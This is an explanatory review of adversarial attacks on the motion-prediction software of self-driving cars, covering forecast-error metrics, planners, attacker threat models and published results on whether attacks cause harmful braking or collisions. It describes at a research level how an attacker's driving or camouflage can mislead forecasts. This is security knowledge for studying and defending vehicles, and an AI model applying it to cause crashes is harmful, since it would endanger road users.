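# From forecasting error to driving harm in attacks on motion prediction

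## How does a self-driving car use forecasts, and how can they be attacked?

Motion prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car needs these forecasts because a gap that is open now may hold another car by the time the self-driving car gets there. An adversarial attack on motion prediction is a deliberate, usually small change to what the car observes, made to spoil the forecast. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first such attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. Researchers usually score these attacks by how far the forecast is from the path the other vehicle actually takes. They cannot tell from that distance alone whether the self-driving car then brakes hard, merges badly or hits something.

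A self-driving car is in the right-hand lane, and another car slightly ahead in the left-hand lane may stay there or cut in. Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle. Its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Detection software finds the neighbouring car in each set of readings, and tracking software links the detections into a history, a short list of the car's recent positions. The predictor, a learned model, uses this history, the histories of other road users and often a map to forecast where each of them will go. The planner uses those forecasts to choose a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The whole sequence repeats a fraction of a second later. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues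 (2025) trace this division into separate components to the DARPA Grand Challenges, US government contests for driverless vehicles that began in 2004.

The history can be very short. nuScenes, a widely used dataset of urban driving, provides two positions per second, and Zhang and colleagues gave their predictors four past positions from it to forecast the next twelve. An attacker who shifts those four positions changes everything the predictor receives about the car's recent motion.

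*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning, which finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning, which selects a manoeuvre such as yielding or changing lane, and motion planning, which computes a trajectory that the car can physically drive. A forecast about the car in the next lane affects the decision to yield and the exact trajectory, but hardly affects the route. Two kinds of forecasting error matter here. The predictor may forecast a cut-in that never happens (a false conflict), or forecast that the car will keep to its lane just before it moves over (a missed conflict).

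### Measuring the error of a forecast

Write $s_t$ for the true position of the neighbouring car at step $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ for the forecast position, and $T$ for the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert_2, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose the car stays in its lane and the forecast has three steps, one per second. The predictor gets the forward distance exactly right, but its forecast drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.0 metres. The ADE is (0.4 + 1.4 + 3.0) / 3 = 1.6 metres and the FDE is 3.0 metres. An urban lane is about 3.7 metres wide in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, so if the car is in the middle of its lane, the last forecast point is more than a metre inside the next lane.

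Most current predictors output several possible futures, or modes, usually with a probability for each. The usual score for such a multimodal prediction counts only the best of the $K$ paths:

$$\text{minFDE} = \min_{k}\,\lVert \hat{s}^{k}_T - s_T\rVert_2, \qquad \text{minADE} = \min_{k}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{k}_t - s_t\rVert_2 .$$

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024) uses the second formula. Wang and colleagues and *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead pick the path with the smallest endpoint error and then average the error along that path. The two versions give different results when a path wanders but happens to finish in the right place.

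If the predictor adds a second, nearly straight path for the neighbouring car, with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the minADE drops to 0.2 metres and the minFDE to 0.3, even if the predictor gives that path a probability of only 5 per cent. Some benchmarks penalise a low probability on the best path. The Brier-minFDE, for instance, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best path. Here it is 0.3 + 0.90 = 1.2.

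The miss rate counts failures instead of metres. Over $N$ road users it is

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\min_k \lVert \hat{s}^{k}_{i,T} - s_{i,T}\rVert_2 > r\right],$$

the share for which no forecast path ends within a radius $r$ of the truth. The Argoverse datasets set $r$ at 2 metres, so the drifting forecast on its own is a miss and the pair of forecasts is not. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, has its own definition of a match, and in Waymo's current version the tolerance varies with direction, with the road user's initial speed and with how far ahead the forecast looks. Miss rates from the two sources are not comparable.

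The best-of-$K$ rule can make a predictor look much more accurate than it does when scored on a single path. Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025), in *CAMNet*, retrained an existing predictor, Forecast-MAE, and scored it both ways on Argoverse 2. The FDE was 4.85 metres with one path and 1.68 metres with the best of six, and the miss rate fell from 44 to 20 per cent. A car on the road can't select the best path this way, because which of the six was closest only becomes clear afterwards.

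### Planners

Rule-based planners follow explicit instructions. The most important one for responding to a neighbouring car is to yield if that car's forecast path crosses the ego vehicle's own. According to Zhang and colleagues, the open-source planning code of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, tries to stop the car behind the crossing point. Such a rule has a threshold, so a small shift in the forecast towards the ego lane may change nothing, but a slightly larger one can trigger a stop. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) connected an attacked predictor to a different rule-based planner, which keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane. The vehicle therefore cannot drive off the road, but it also cannot swerve to avoid others.

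Other planners generate many candidate trajectories $\tau$, compute a cost for each and take the cheapest. A simple cost might look like this:

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t}\Big[\,w_1\,c_{\text{progress}}(\tau_t) + w_2\,c_{\text{comfort}}(\tau_t) + w_3\,c_{\text{proximity}}(\tau_t, \hat{s}_t)\Big].$$

The first term penalises slow progress, the second harsh braking and steering, and the third closeness to the forecast positions of other road users. The weights $w$ set the balance between them. Only the third term depends on the forecast. Model predictive control is a common method of this kind. It uses a model of the car's dynamics to find the best controls for the next few seconds, carries out only the first part of that plan, and then solves the problem again from the car's new position. The second planner of Cao and colleagues samples possible paths from a lattice fitted to the road and uses model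 predictive control to drive them. Because this planner can steer around a threat, it can also steer off the road.

A third family, end-to-end networks, learns the whole process from sensor data to plan. Some are a single block with no separate forecast, which Wang and colleagues consider a drawback because it leaves engineers no prediction of the surrounding traffic to check. Others have distinct perception, prediction and planning modules that are trained together. These modules may run in sequence, in parallel on a shared bird's-eye view of the scene, or in a mixture of the two.

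Forecasts and plans should influence each other, since a neighbouring driver may hold back if the ego vehicle speeds up. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), however, most existing systems condition the ego path on the forecasts but not the forecasts on the ego path. An error in the forecast then passes directly into planning. A predictor can include both the possibility that a neighbouring car stays in its lane and the possibility that it cuts in. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) points out that a planner has to choose a single trajectory, which must remain safe and drivable when a controller executes it.

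### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and log replay

In an open-loop test, the software computes a forecast or plan once and never revises it. Ordinary forecasting benchmarks are open-loop in the strictest sense, because they compare the forecast with a recording and no ego vehicle drives. A planner can also run open-loop, as in one experiment by Cao and colleagues, where the ego vehicle makes a six-second plan and follows it to the end. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle acts, observes the result and replans, as it does every half second in their second setting.

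An open-loop test can exaggerate the harm from a brief forecasting error. Suppose that one forecast wrongly puts the neighbouring car in the ego lane and the next forecast is correct. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle brakes for as long as its plan lasts, whereas in a closed-loop test it can replan and release the brake half a second later. Even half a second of hard braking may be harmful, though, if a lorry is close behind.

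Both of those settings used log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. In real traffic, as Wang and colleagues explain, the forecast affects how the ego vehicle drives, which affects how others drive, which affects what the ego vehicle observes at the next step. In log replay, a car behind the ego vehicle keeps its recorded speed even if the ego vehicle stops in front of it, so some simulated rear-end collisions would probably not happen with a human driving the car behind. Log replay can also miss collisions, because replayed drivers never panic and swerve into the next lane in response to the ego vehicle.

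### The attacker

In the usual threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do), the attacker drives a neighbouring car. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who picks an upcoming period of a few seconds, computes an adversarial trajectory for it by slightly altering a normal path, and then drives exactly that trajectory, perhaps using software to steer. The ego vehicle's sensors work properly throughout and locate the attacker's car correctly, but the forecast of where that car will go is wrong. In their paper's opening example, the attacker's car goes straight on, but the predictor forecasts a lane change, so the ego vehicle brakes to let it in.

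In symbols, let $H$ be the normal history of the attacker's car, $\Delta$ the alteration, $P$ the predictor and $F$ the car's true future. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; f\big(P(H+\Delta),\,F\big) \quad \text{subject to } H+\Delta \in C,$$

where $f$ is the ADE, the FDE or the deviation in one chosen direction, and $C$ is the set of trajectories that a real car could drive without looking reckless. Zhang and colleagues allow each position to move by at most 1 metre by default, on the reasoning that a car 1.7 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has a metre to spare on either side. They also bound speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration by the statistics of the dataset.

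Cao and colleagues think those statistics are too crude, and note that the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. That figure doesn't support their criticism, because Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 2.55 m/s² for forward acceleration on nuScenes. Their criticism of steering has better support, because when Cao and colleagues ran the earlier method, roughly a tenth or more of its trajectories turned more sharply than a car can. Their own attack changes acceleration and curvature, then uses a simple vehicle model to compute the resulting positions.

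Both groups also extend the attack from one forecast to several in a row. This is harder because one set of positions has to mislead every forecast in the series, but it is closer to what would happen with a planner that keeps replanning.

An attacker may instead corrupt the car's sensor data without changing the traffic itself. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks end-to-end planners this way. It alters the camera input, digitally or physically, and optimises the alteration directly for a plan that charges ahead or slows abruptly. An end-to-end planner need not produce a separate forecast to score.

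Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the predictor's parameters and can use gradients to compute which small change raises the error fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Zhang and colleagues built both kinds of attack. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the feedback further, to a yes or no on whether the forecast error exceeds a set amount. The search starts from an altered path that already causes an error that large and moves it step by step closer to the original, keeping only the steps for which the answer is still yes.

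Even this attacker has more access than a stranger on the road would. Each yes-or-no answer comes from comparing a forecast with the true future, and the search can take up to a thousand rounds. An attacker can't query another company's car this way in traffic, so they would need their own copy of the predictor or a substitute similar enough for the attack to transfer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists such surrogate models among black-box methods.

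Many studies also assume that the attacker knows the future paths of all the other vehicles, which no driver does. The predictor's input includes those vehicles, so computing an adversarial trajectory for the next three seconds requires knowing where they will be during that time. Cao and colleagues make this assumption openly. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system, and want to find out what a powerful attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters. In 75 scenes, their attacker had to forecast the other vehicles' movements, using the predictor under attack, and still produced 95 per cent of the error that came from knowing the true movements. Their explanation is that the forecast for a car depends mostly on that car's own trajectory. The result suggests that the assumption matters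 little for forecast error, at least for the one predictor tested, but it is weaker evidence about the driving, which also depends on where the other vehicles are.

An attacker's driving has to work through several steps to cause a crash, and the attack can fail at each. First, the altered input has to produce a wrong forecast. The wrong forecast then has to change the self-driving car's plan, and an error about a car that it will never meet is unlikely to do so. Finally, the changed plan has to cause harm, and the same sudden braking that causes a collision in dense traffic may be harmless on an empty road. ADE and FDE measure only the first step, which is why Cao and colleagues warn that a large ADE does not by itself entail a collision.

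## How much do attacks raise displacement error, and what does that rise show?

Zhang and colleagues raised the ADE of the forecasts they attacked by an average of 167 per cent and the FDE by 150 per cent, without shifting any past position of the attacker's car by more than a metre. They tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets: Apolloscape and nuScenes, which contain city driving, and NGSIM, which contains highway driving. Of the predictors, FQA takes only past positions as input, GRIP++ also takes each car's heading, and Trajectron++ takes the cars' dynamics and, in one version, a map.

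Results vary widely around these averages. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, the attack raised the ADE from 1.31 to 7.11 metres, more than fivefold. For GRIP++ on NGSIM, the ADE rose only 27 per cent, from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, but the resulting error was larger. A percentage rise therefore depends heavily on how accurate the predictor was before the attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a gradient attack raised one model's ADE at a road crossing about sixtyfold, from 0.05 to 3.24 metres, yet the resulting error was less than half that of Trajectron++ under attack on Apolloscape.

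A model that is more accurate than another in normal traffic can also be less accurate under attack. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had a lower ADE than FQA in normal traffic (1.31 metres against 2.37) but a higher one under attack (7.11 against 5.64). Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so altering the earlier ones has little effect on its predictions.

### Error in a chosen direction

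ADE and FDE ignore direction. A forecast 3 metres too far to the left scores the same as one 3 metres too far ahead, but only the first looks like a lane change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the average deviation in one direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{s}_t - s_t)\cdot r_t .$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ and $s_t$ are the forecast and true positions, as before, and $r_t$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's true direction of travel. The dot product gives the error along $r_t$, with error in the opposite direction counted as negative. If a forecast is 2 metres too far left at one step and 2 metres too far right at the next, its ADE over the two steps is 2 metres, but its average leftward deviation is zero.

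Attacks aimed at a single direction produced an average deviation of 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres along the road. The deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane, in 62.2 per cent of attacks. Zhang and colleagues believe that a deviation this large will probably affect the ego vehicle, because the last forecast point is then likely to be in a different lane. They base this judgement on a few case studies. They did not feed all the attacked forecasts to a planner and count how often it reacted, so 62.2 per cent is not a rate of hard braking or collisions.

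The threshold can misclassify forecasts in both directions. The earlier forecast that drifts towards the ego lane by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.0 metres has an average deviation of 1.6 metres, which is under the threshold, although its last point is more than a metre inside the ego lane. In Zhang and colleagues' main example of a hard stop, the attack caused an average deviation of only 1.27 metres. Conversely, a forecast that wrongly moves a car 2 metres away from the ego vehicle exceeds the threshold but gives the planner no reason to brake.

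Half a lane's width also means little for errors along the road, where the size of the gap between vehicles matters more. Zhang and colleagues still seem to apply the same 1.85 metres to these errors. On NGSIM, GRIP++'s forecasts were on average 5.30 metres behind the car's true position before any attack. The attack that pushed them further back raised this to 5.85 metres, so most of the deviation existed before the attack.

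Even when alterations were limited to 0.2 metres, roughly the width of a tyre, the ADE on Apolloscape rose by 86 per cent, and 27 per cent of deviations exceeded half a lane. With the usual 1-metre limit, the figures were 239 per cent and 53.6 per cent.

### An error that has to last

The results so far are for attacks on a single forecast. On Apolloscape, which has two positions per second, Zhang and colleagues also tried to distort six consecutive forecasts, spanning three seconds. The share of deviations larger than half a lane fell from 53.6 per cent for a single forecast to 22 per cent for six.

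Each forecast uses a history of the latest six positions, so an attacker who wants to disrupt six consecutive forecasts must choose eleven positions, most of which appear in several histories. A slight swerve just before one forecast will be in the middle of the history used a second later, where it may have less effect or even shift the forecast in the opposite direction.

The rise in ADE shrank proportionally less than the directional errors did. It fell from 239 to 142 per cent, whereas the sideways deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres and the deviation along the road from 6.31 to 1.55 metres. Keeping the forecasts wrong seems easier than keeping them wrong in one chosen direction. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs to control the direction, so ADE overstates the sustained attack's strength for that purpose.

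The longer false forecasts of a conflict last, the more speed the ego vehicle loses. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and releases the brake when the next forecast, half a second later, is correct, it loses 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. After three seconds of false forecasts, it would have lost up to 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h, which is enough to stop it on most city streets. An attack that hides a real conflict, such as a cut-in, also has to last, because one correct forecast may be enough to reveal it. The attacker therefore has to spoil nearly every forecast until it is too late for the ego vehicle to react.

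How long a bad forecast lasts also depends on how often the software makes a new one. Apollo 6.0, the version of Baidu's software that Zhang and colleagues used, takes in ten positions per second. If it also forecasts ten times per second, a bad forecast lasts a tenth of a second, and an attacker who wants three seconds of error has to spoil about thirty forecasts.

### Attacks under realistic limits on driving

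A car may be unable to drive the altered path even if every position stays within a metre of the original. Cao and colleagues reran the earlier attack with limits taken from real vehicles, including one on how sharply the car can turn. With these limits, the ADE rose by at most 3 per cent across four versions of two predictors.

Part of this difference comes from the rerun itself, so it is weaker evidence against the original results than it looks. In the rerun, Cao and colleagues allowed 30 optimisation steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 100. Even before the correction, the attack in the rerun raised the ADE of Trajectron++ without a map by only 31 per cent on nuScenes, compared with the 64 per cent Zhang and colleagues had reported.

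Cao and colleagues' attack alters acceleration and steering directly and did much better under realistic limits. They ran it on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, against the predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. AgentFormer lets one car's past directly influence the forecast for another. The off-road rate is the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area. Each cell shows the value before and after the attack.

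| Predictor | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 | 3.81 → 5.75 | 28.2% → 44.0% | 4.7% → 10.4% |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 | 4.82 → 6.01 | 35.0% → 49.8% | 7.3% → 13.3% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 | 4.10 → 8.56 | 35.1% → 57.2% | 7.9% → 15.9% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 | 5.00 → 9.36 | 41.1% → 76.8% | 9.6% → 17.8% |

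The ADE rose by 70 to 85 per cent, and no altered path broke the turning limit. Human judges thought only 4.4 per cent of the altered paths violated traffic rules. An attacker can therefore cause substantial prediction errors with driving that looks normal.

The off-road rate, which is how often the forecast takes another car off the road, roughly doubled, but it doesn't measure where the ego vehicle goes. If the forecast takes the other car off the far side of the road, there may be no conflict with the ego vehicle. Cao and colleagues also weighted the errors by their importance to a planner, and the weighted errors rose less than the unweighted ones.

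### DTP-Attack

In March 2026, Li and colleagues reported comparable or larger errors with DTP-Attack, which needs only yes-or-no answers about the forecast. They first used it to make the forecast show a false manoeuvre, such as a turn or sudden braking. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the forecast in the chosen direction by an average of more than 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road, and if the altered path passed a check against a vehicle model. The attack succeeded 76 to 81 per cent of the time against predictors without a map and 41 per cent of the time against Trajectron++ with a map, which suggests that a map offers some protection.

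When Li and colleagues used the attack to increase error in general, the ADE grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. On Apolloscape, the miss rate of Trajectron++ rose from 3 to 55 per cent. The factors are less informative than they look, because the researchers set a target error in advance and the search shrinks the alteration until the error is just above that target. On Apolloscape the target ADE was 3.5 metres, and the attacked predictors had ADEs of 4.23 and 4.68 metres. The factor of 4.2 is for Trajectron++, whose normal ADE there was 1.00 metre. A higher target would have produced a higher factor, but the alteration would have been more visible.

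Li and colleagues write that a false left turn would trigger emergency braking, but they didn't connect a planner to test this. Zhang and colleagues connected one in a few case studies, and Cao and colleagues did so across many simulated scenes.

### When the "error" is a correct forecast

For all these attacks, displacement error is the distance between the forecast made from the altered history and the path the car actually took after its original history. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that a car with the altered history may be unable to follow that recorded path at all.

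Their example is a car that intends to turn left across the path of an oncoming ego vehicle. The attacker wants the predictor to forecast that the car won't turn. But altering the car's approach may leave it in a position, or at a speed, from which it can no longer make the turn. If the predictor now forecasts that the car will go straight on, the displacement error measured against the recorded left turn is very large, but the forecast is correct for the altered car and the attack has not deceived the ego vehicle.

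A variant that Cao and colleagues tested suggests how much this could matter. The attack in the table above fixes the car's state at the start of the history but lets its state at the moment of the forecast change. In the variant, the car must end the history in its recorded state, so it should still be able to drive the recorded future. The variant raised ADE by only 15 to 32 per cent. The unreachable future may not explain the whole difference, because predictors rely heavily on a car's latest position, which the variant does not change.

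Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried to join the altered history to the recorded future in *SA-Attack*. They first search for a path shape that misleads the predictor, then simulate a car that follows this shape and steers towards the first recorded position after the history ends. The simulated car's acceleration stayed below 1.8 m/s² in every scene, and the ADE still rose by 120 per cent and the FDE by 82 per cent. This only partly answers the objection, since a car could reach the right position at the wrong speed for the recorded motion that follows. They did not test a planner either.

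Schumann and colleagues address this by altering the future as well as the past. Their method changes the car's acceleration and steering from the start of the history to the end of the future, and a vehicle model turns the changed controls into one continuous path. To keep the car on the same manoeuvre, they add a penalty of the form $-\ln(0.9 - d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the original path. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. In the future part, $d$ is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may drive faster or slower but must complete the left turn.

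They tested this on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns, which 16 people had driven in a simulator. The forecasts covered 1.2 seconds. These are the results of attacks that aimed to maximise the ADE:

| What the attacker may alter | ADE (m) | Average acceleration of the altered car (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Past positions, limited only by distance | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, limited by dataset statistics (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 3.073 | 49.4 |
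| Past acceleration and steering | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Past and future acceleration and steering, with the future kept near the recorded path | 0.250 | 0.9 |

No car can accelerate at around 50 m/s², five times the acceleration of gravity, so the two largest errors are weak evidence about real attacks. They also aren't evidence that Zhang and colleagues' original paths were this extreme, because the apparent acceleration depends on how often positions are recorded. If an attacker shifts one position by a distance $\delta$, the apparent acceleration at that point changes by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. A shift of 0.2 metres adds 1.6 m/s² with two positions per second, as in nuScenes, but 40 m/s² with ten per second, as in the simulator data. The method also takes its limits from dataset statistics, and collisions in the simulator data loosened those limits.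 On data with two positions per second, Yin and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the method's paths needed more than 6 m/s².

The fall from 1.030 to 0.250 metres bears more directly on the objection. Constraining the future removed about 85 per cent of the error that the attack had added. Correct forecasts that the metric had counted as wrong may not account for all of that error, because the constraint also reduced the largest shift in the past positions from 0.84 to 0.15 metres on average. When Schumann and colleagues aimed the same constrained attack at the FDE, the ADE rose further, to 0.581 metres, five times its normal value. The predictor is therefore still vulnerable, but much less so than the unconstrained attacks suggest. This evidence comes from one predictor and one manoeuvre, without a planner. Their separate attack to conceal a real collision hardly changed the ADE.

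Newer predictors gave a very different result. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, attacked three of them on recordings of German roundabouts, again with limits on the future path and no planner. With alterations of up to 1 metre, the best-of-six ADE rose from 1.74 to 2.32 metres for ADAPT (34 per cent), from 1.65 to 14.49 metres for AutoBot, and from 1.36 to 10.23 metres for Wayformer.

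AutoBot's error was almost the same, 14.48 metres, when the limit was only 0.25 metres, and it barely changed when the attack had targeted ADAPT instead. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to the predictor in the victim's car. Another possible explanation is that the attack also smooths the trajectories, and this smoothing raises AutoBot's and Wayformer's errors whatever else the attack changes. Running the predictors on smoothed but otherwise unaltered trajectories would help show which explanation is right.

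The objection about unreachable futures doesn't apply if the attacker changes how a car looks but not how it moves. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes camouflage that makes the ego vehicle misjudge another car's position. In one case, the other car was preparing to turn right and the ego vehicle planned to overtake it. Over three frames, the error in the other car's perceived position grew from 0.42 to 1.16 metres, so the car seemed to drift left. Its forecast path moved towards the ego vehicle's path, and the planner abandoned the overtake.

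## Why can the same forecast error be harmless or dangerous?

The cost $J$ from earlier shows when a forecast error changes the plan, and when the new plan is worse. With $\hat{s}$ as the forecast and $s$ as what the other road users really do, the planner picks

$$\tau^*(\hat{s}) = \arg\min_{\tau} J(\tau, \hat{s}),$$

and the cost of having planned with the wrong forecast is

$$R = J(\tau^*(\hat{s}),\, s) - \min_{\tau} J(\tau, s).$$

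If the wrong forecast leads to the same plan as the right one, $R$ is zero, however large the ADE. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) calls $R$ regret, though it defines it with rewards instead of costs. In the paper's three examples, wrongly predicting that parked cars will turn has no effect on the driving, wrongly predicting that a stopped truck will move off leads to a collision, and wrongly predicting that nearby cars will change lane only makes the ego vehicle drive inefficiently.

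They also ran the predictor AgentFormer with a model predictive control planner in 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, without any attack, and ranked the scenes by ADE and by regret. About seven of the 20 worst scenes by ADE (35 per cent) were also among the 20 worst by regret. Two random lists of 20 would share about four, so ADE wasn't much better than chance at finding the scenes where prediction errors led to worse driving. In one scene with a high ADE and low regret, most of the error came from repeated predictions that a distant car would change lanes.

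Regret is also an imperfect measure, because Nakamura and colleagues compare the chosen plan with the alternatives while holding the other drivers' movements fixed. In real traffic, those drivers might have reacted differently to a different plan.

### Decision thresholds

Suppose the planner yields to any car that is forecast to enter the ego lane, and a 1.7-metre-wide car is centred in the neighbouring 3.7-metre lane, which leaves one metre between the car and the ego lane. A forecast that is 0.9 metres too far towards the ego lane doesn't change the plan, but one that is 1.1 metres too far makes the ego vehicle brake.

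Planners that compare costs have thresholds too. As the other car's forecast position gets closer to the ego vehicle's path, the cost of keeping speed rises gradually, but the planner keeps choosing that plan until braking has a lower cost. The ego vehicle may slow slightly before then, but it still either goes first or gives way.

Many braking rules use the time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. One simple planner in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) warns when this time falls to 4 seconds and brakes when it falls to 2. If the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), it brakes at 30 metres, so a 1-metre error in the other car's position can trigger braking at 30.5 metres but not at 45. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl,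 2025) tests an emergency brake in simulation with a threshold of 1.2 seconds, or 18 metres at the same speed, so the same error at 30.5 metres would not trigger it.

Because the same forecast error can be harmless or dangerous, no fixed number of metres separates safe forecasts from unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues used their judgement to set a limit of half a lane, and *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes its 1-metre limit as a practical tolerance that nobody has validated against outcomes.

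A stricter threshold for braking reduces needless stops but misses more collisions. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that acts only after several consecutive sensor scans agree. In trials with crossing traffic, it braked in only 1.12 per cent of the 71,497 cases that needed no braking, but it failed to brake in 24.2 per cent of the 34,663 collisions that it could have avoided. The designers accept these misses because they expect the main driving software to deal with most crossings first. An attacker would probably find it hard to trigger such a brake with a false conflict, but the brake might more easily fail to respond to a real conflict that the forecast missed.

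### Two errors of 2 metres

The ego vehicle, also 1.7 metres wide, is in the middle of its own 3.7-metre lane. The neighbouring car is slightly ahead in the next lane and will stay there, with 2 metres between the two cars' sides. One forecast places the neighbouring car 2 metres too close to the ego vehicle at every step, and another places it 2 metres too far away. Both have an ADE and an FDE of 2 metres. The planner brakes in response to the first forecast because it shows no sideways gap, while the second shows a gap of 4 metres, so the ego vehicle carries on as before.

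Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, simulated a similar pair of forecasts for two vehicles meeting head-on. Both forecasts had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. To weight these displacement errors, they computed how sensitive the ego vehicle's planning cost was to each forecast. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that veered away, and 0.57 for the true path. These values are slopes of the cost function, so they suggest which forecast is more likely to change the plan but don't show that it would.

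Forecasting another car too far from the ego vehicle is harmless only if that car stays away. If it is about to cut in, a forecast that places it 2 metres too far away hides the danger, and the opposite error, which would otherwise have caused needless braking, is closer to being useful. Ganiuly and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they distorted the perceived distance to obstacles. Overestimating it by 20 per cent delayed highway braking by an average of half a second. Underestimating it made emergency braking 46 per cent more frequent in stop-and-go traffic and cut the average speed by 8 per cent.

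### Timing, distance and duration

When a forecast has the right path but the wrong timing, a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. Suppose the ego vehicle will reach a crossing in 2.5 seconds, and a 4.5-metre-long car is approaching from the side at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the ego lane. If the car keeps its speed, its rear leaves the lane after 1.8 seconds and the ego vehicle can drive on. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the car will slow at 3 m/s², the forecast car is still in the lane when the ego vehicle arrives, so the planner has to brake. If it wrongly forecasts slowing at 6 m/s², the forecast car stops before the lane and there is no conflict. When the ego vehicle reaches the crossing, the first forecast is wrong by 9 metres and the second by 17 metres.

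Errors about distant road users usually matter little. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) gives a cost function with a bell-shaped penalty centred on the other vehicle, which is high near that vehicle and almost flat further away. When the other vehicle was unlikely to affect the ego vehicle's route, the cost's sensitivity to the forecast was close to zero for every forecast tested, right or wrong. Whether an error matters also depends on what the ego vehicle is about to do. An error about a fast car approaching from behind in the next lane is irrelevant until the ego vehicle plans to move into that lane.

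The evidence on duration comes from errors in perception, but a briefly wrong forecast would pose much the same problem for a planner. When Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a phantom obstacle on the highway, the ego vehicle made an emergency stop in 41.8 per cent of runs, and in nearly three quarters of those the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When they made the real car in front disappear for more than 0.4 seconds, the ego vehicle braked 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. Part of that delay came after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

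These percentages depend on a deliberately simple controller, and some of the reported figures seem inconsistent. The time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in normal runs, yet a brake with a threshold of 1.2 seconds triggered in 6.1 per cent of them. Errors in the controller's perceived distances might explain this, but Ganiuly and colleagues don't say so.

### False conflicts

A false conflict may make the ego vehicle brake on an open road, or abandon a merge and stop at the end of a slip road. The misjudged car never enters the ego vehicle's path, so the main danger is a collision from behind. In Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change, the planner's rule required a deceleration of 12 m/s², which no driver following closely would expect.

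Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and then keeps its new speed, the gap shrinks by 4.5 metres before the driver behind matches that speed with equally hard braking, and the cars don't collide. If the false conflict persists and the ego vehicle brakes to a stop, the cars collide, because the driver behind travels 22.5 metres before braking and would need a gap at least that long.

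Ganiuly and colleagues measured something close to this risk. Immediately after false braking, the headway (the time between one vehicle and the next) fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs.

### Missed conflicts

When the predictor fails to forecast a conflict, the ego vehicle brakes late for a car cutting in, or merges into a gap that another driver is about to fill. It can then collide with the road user whose path the predictor got wrong.

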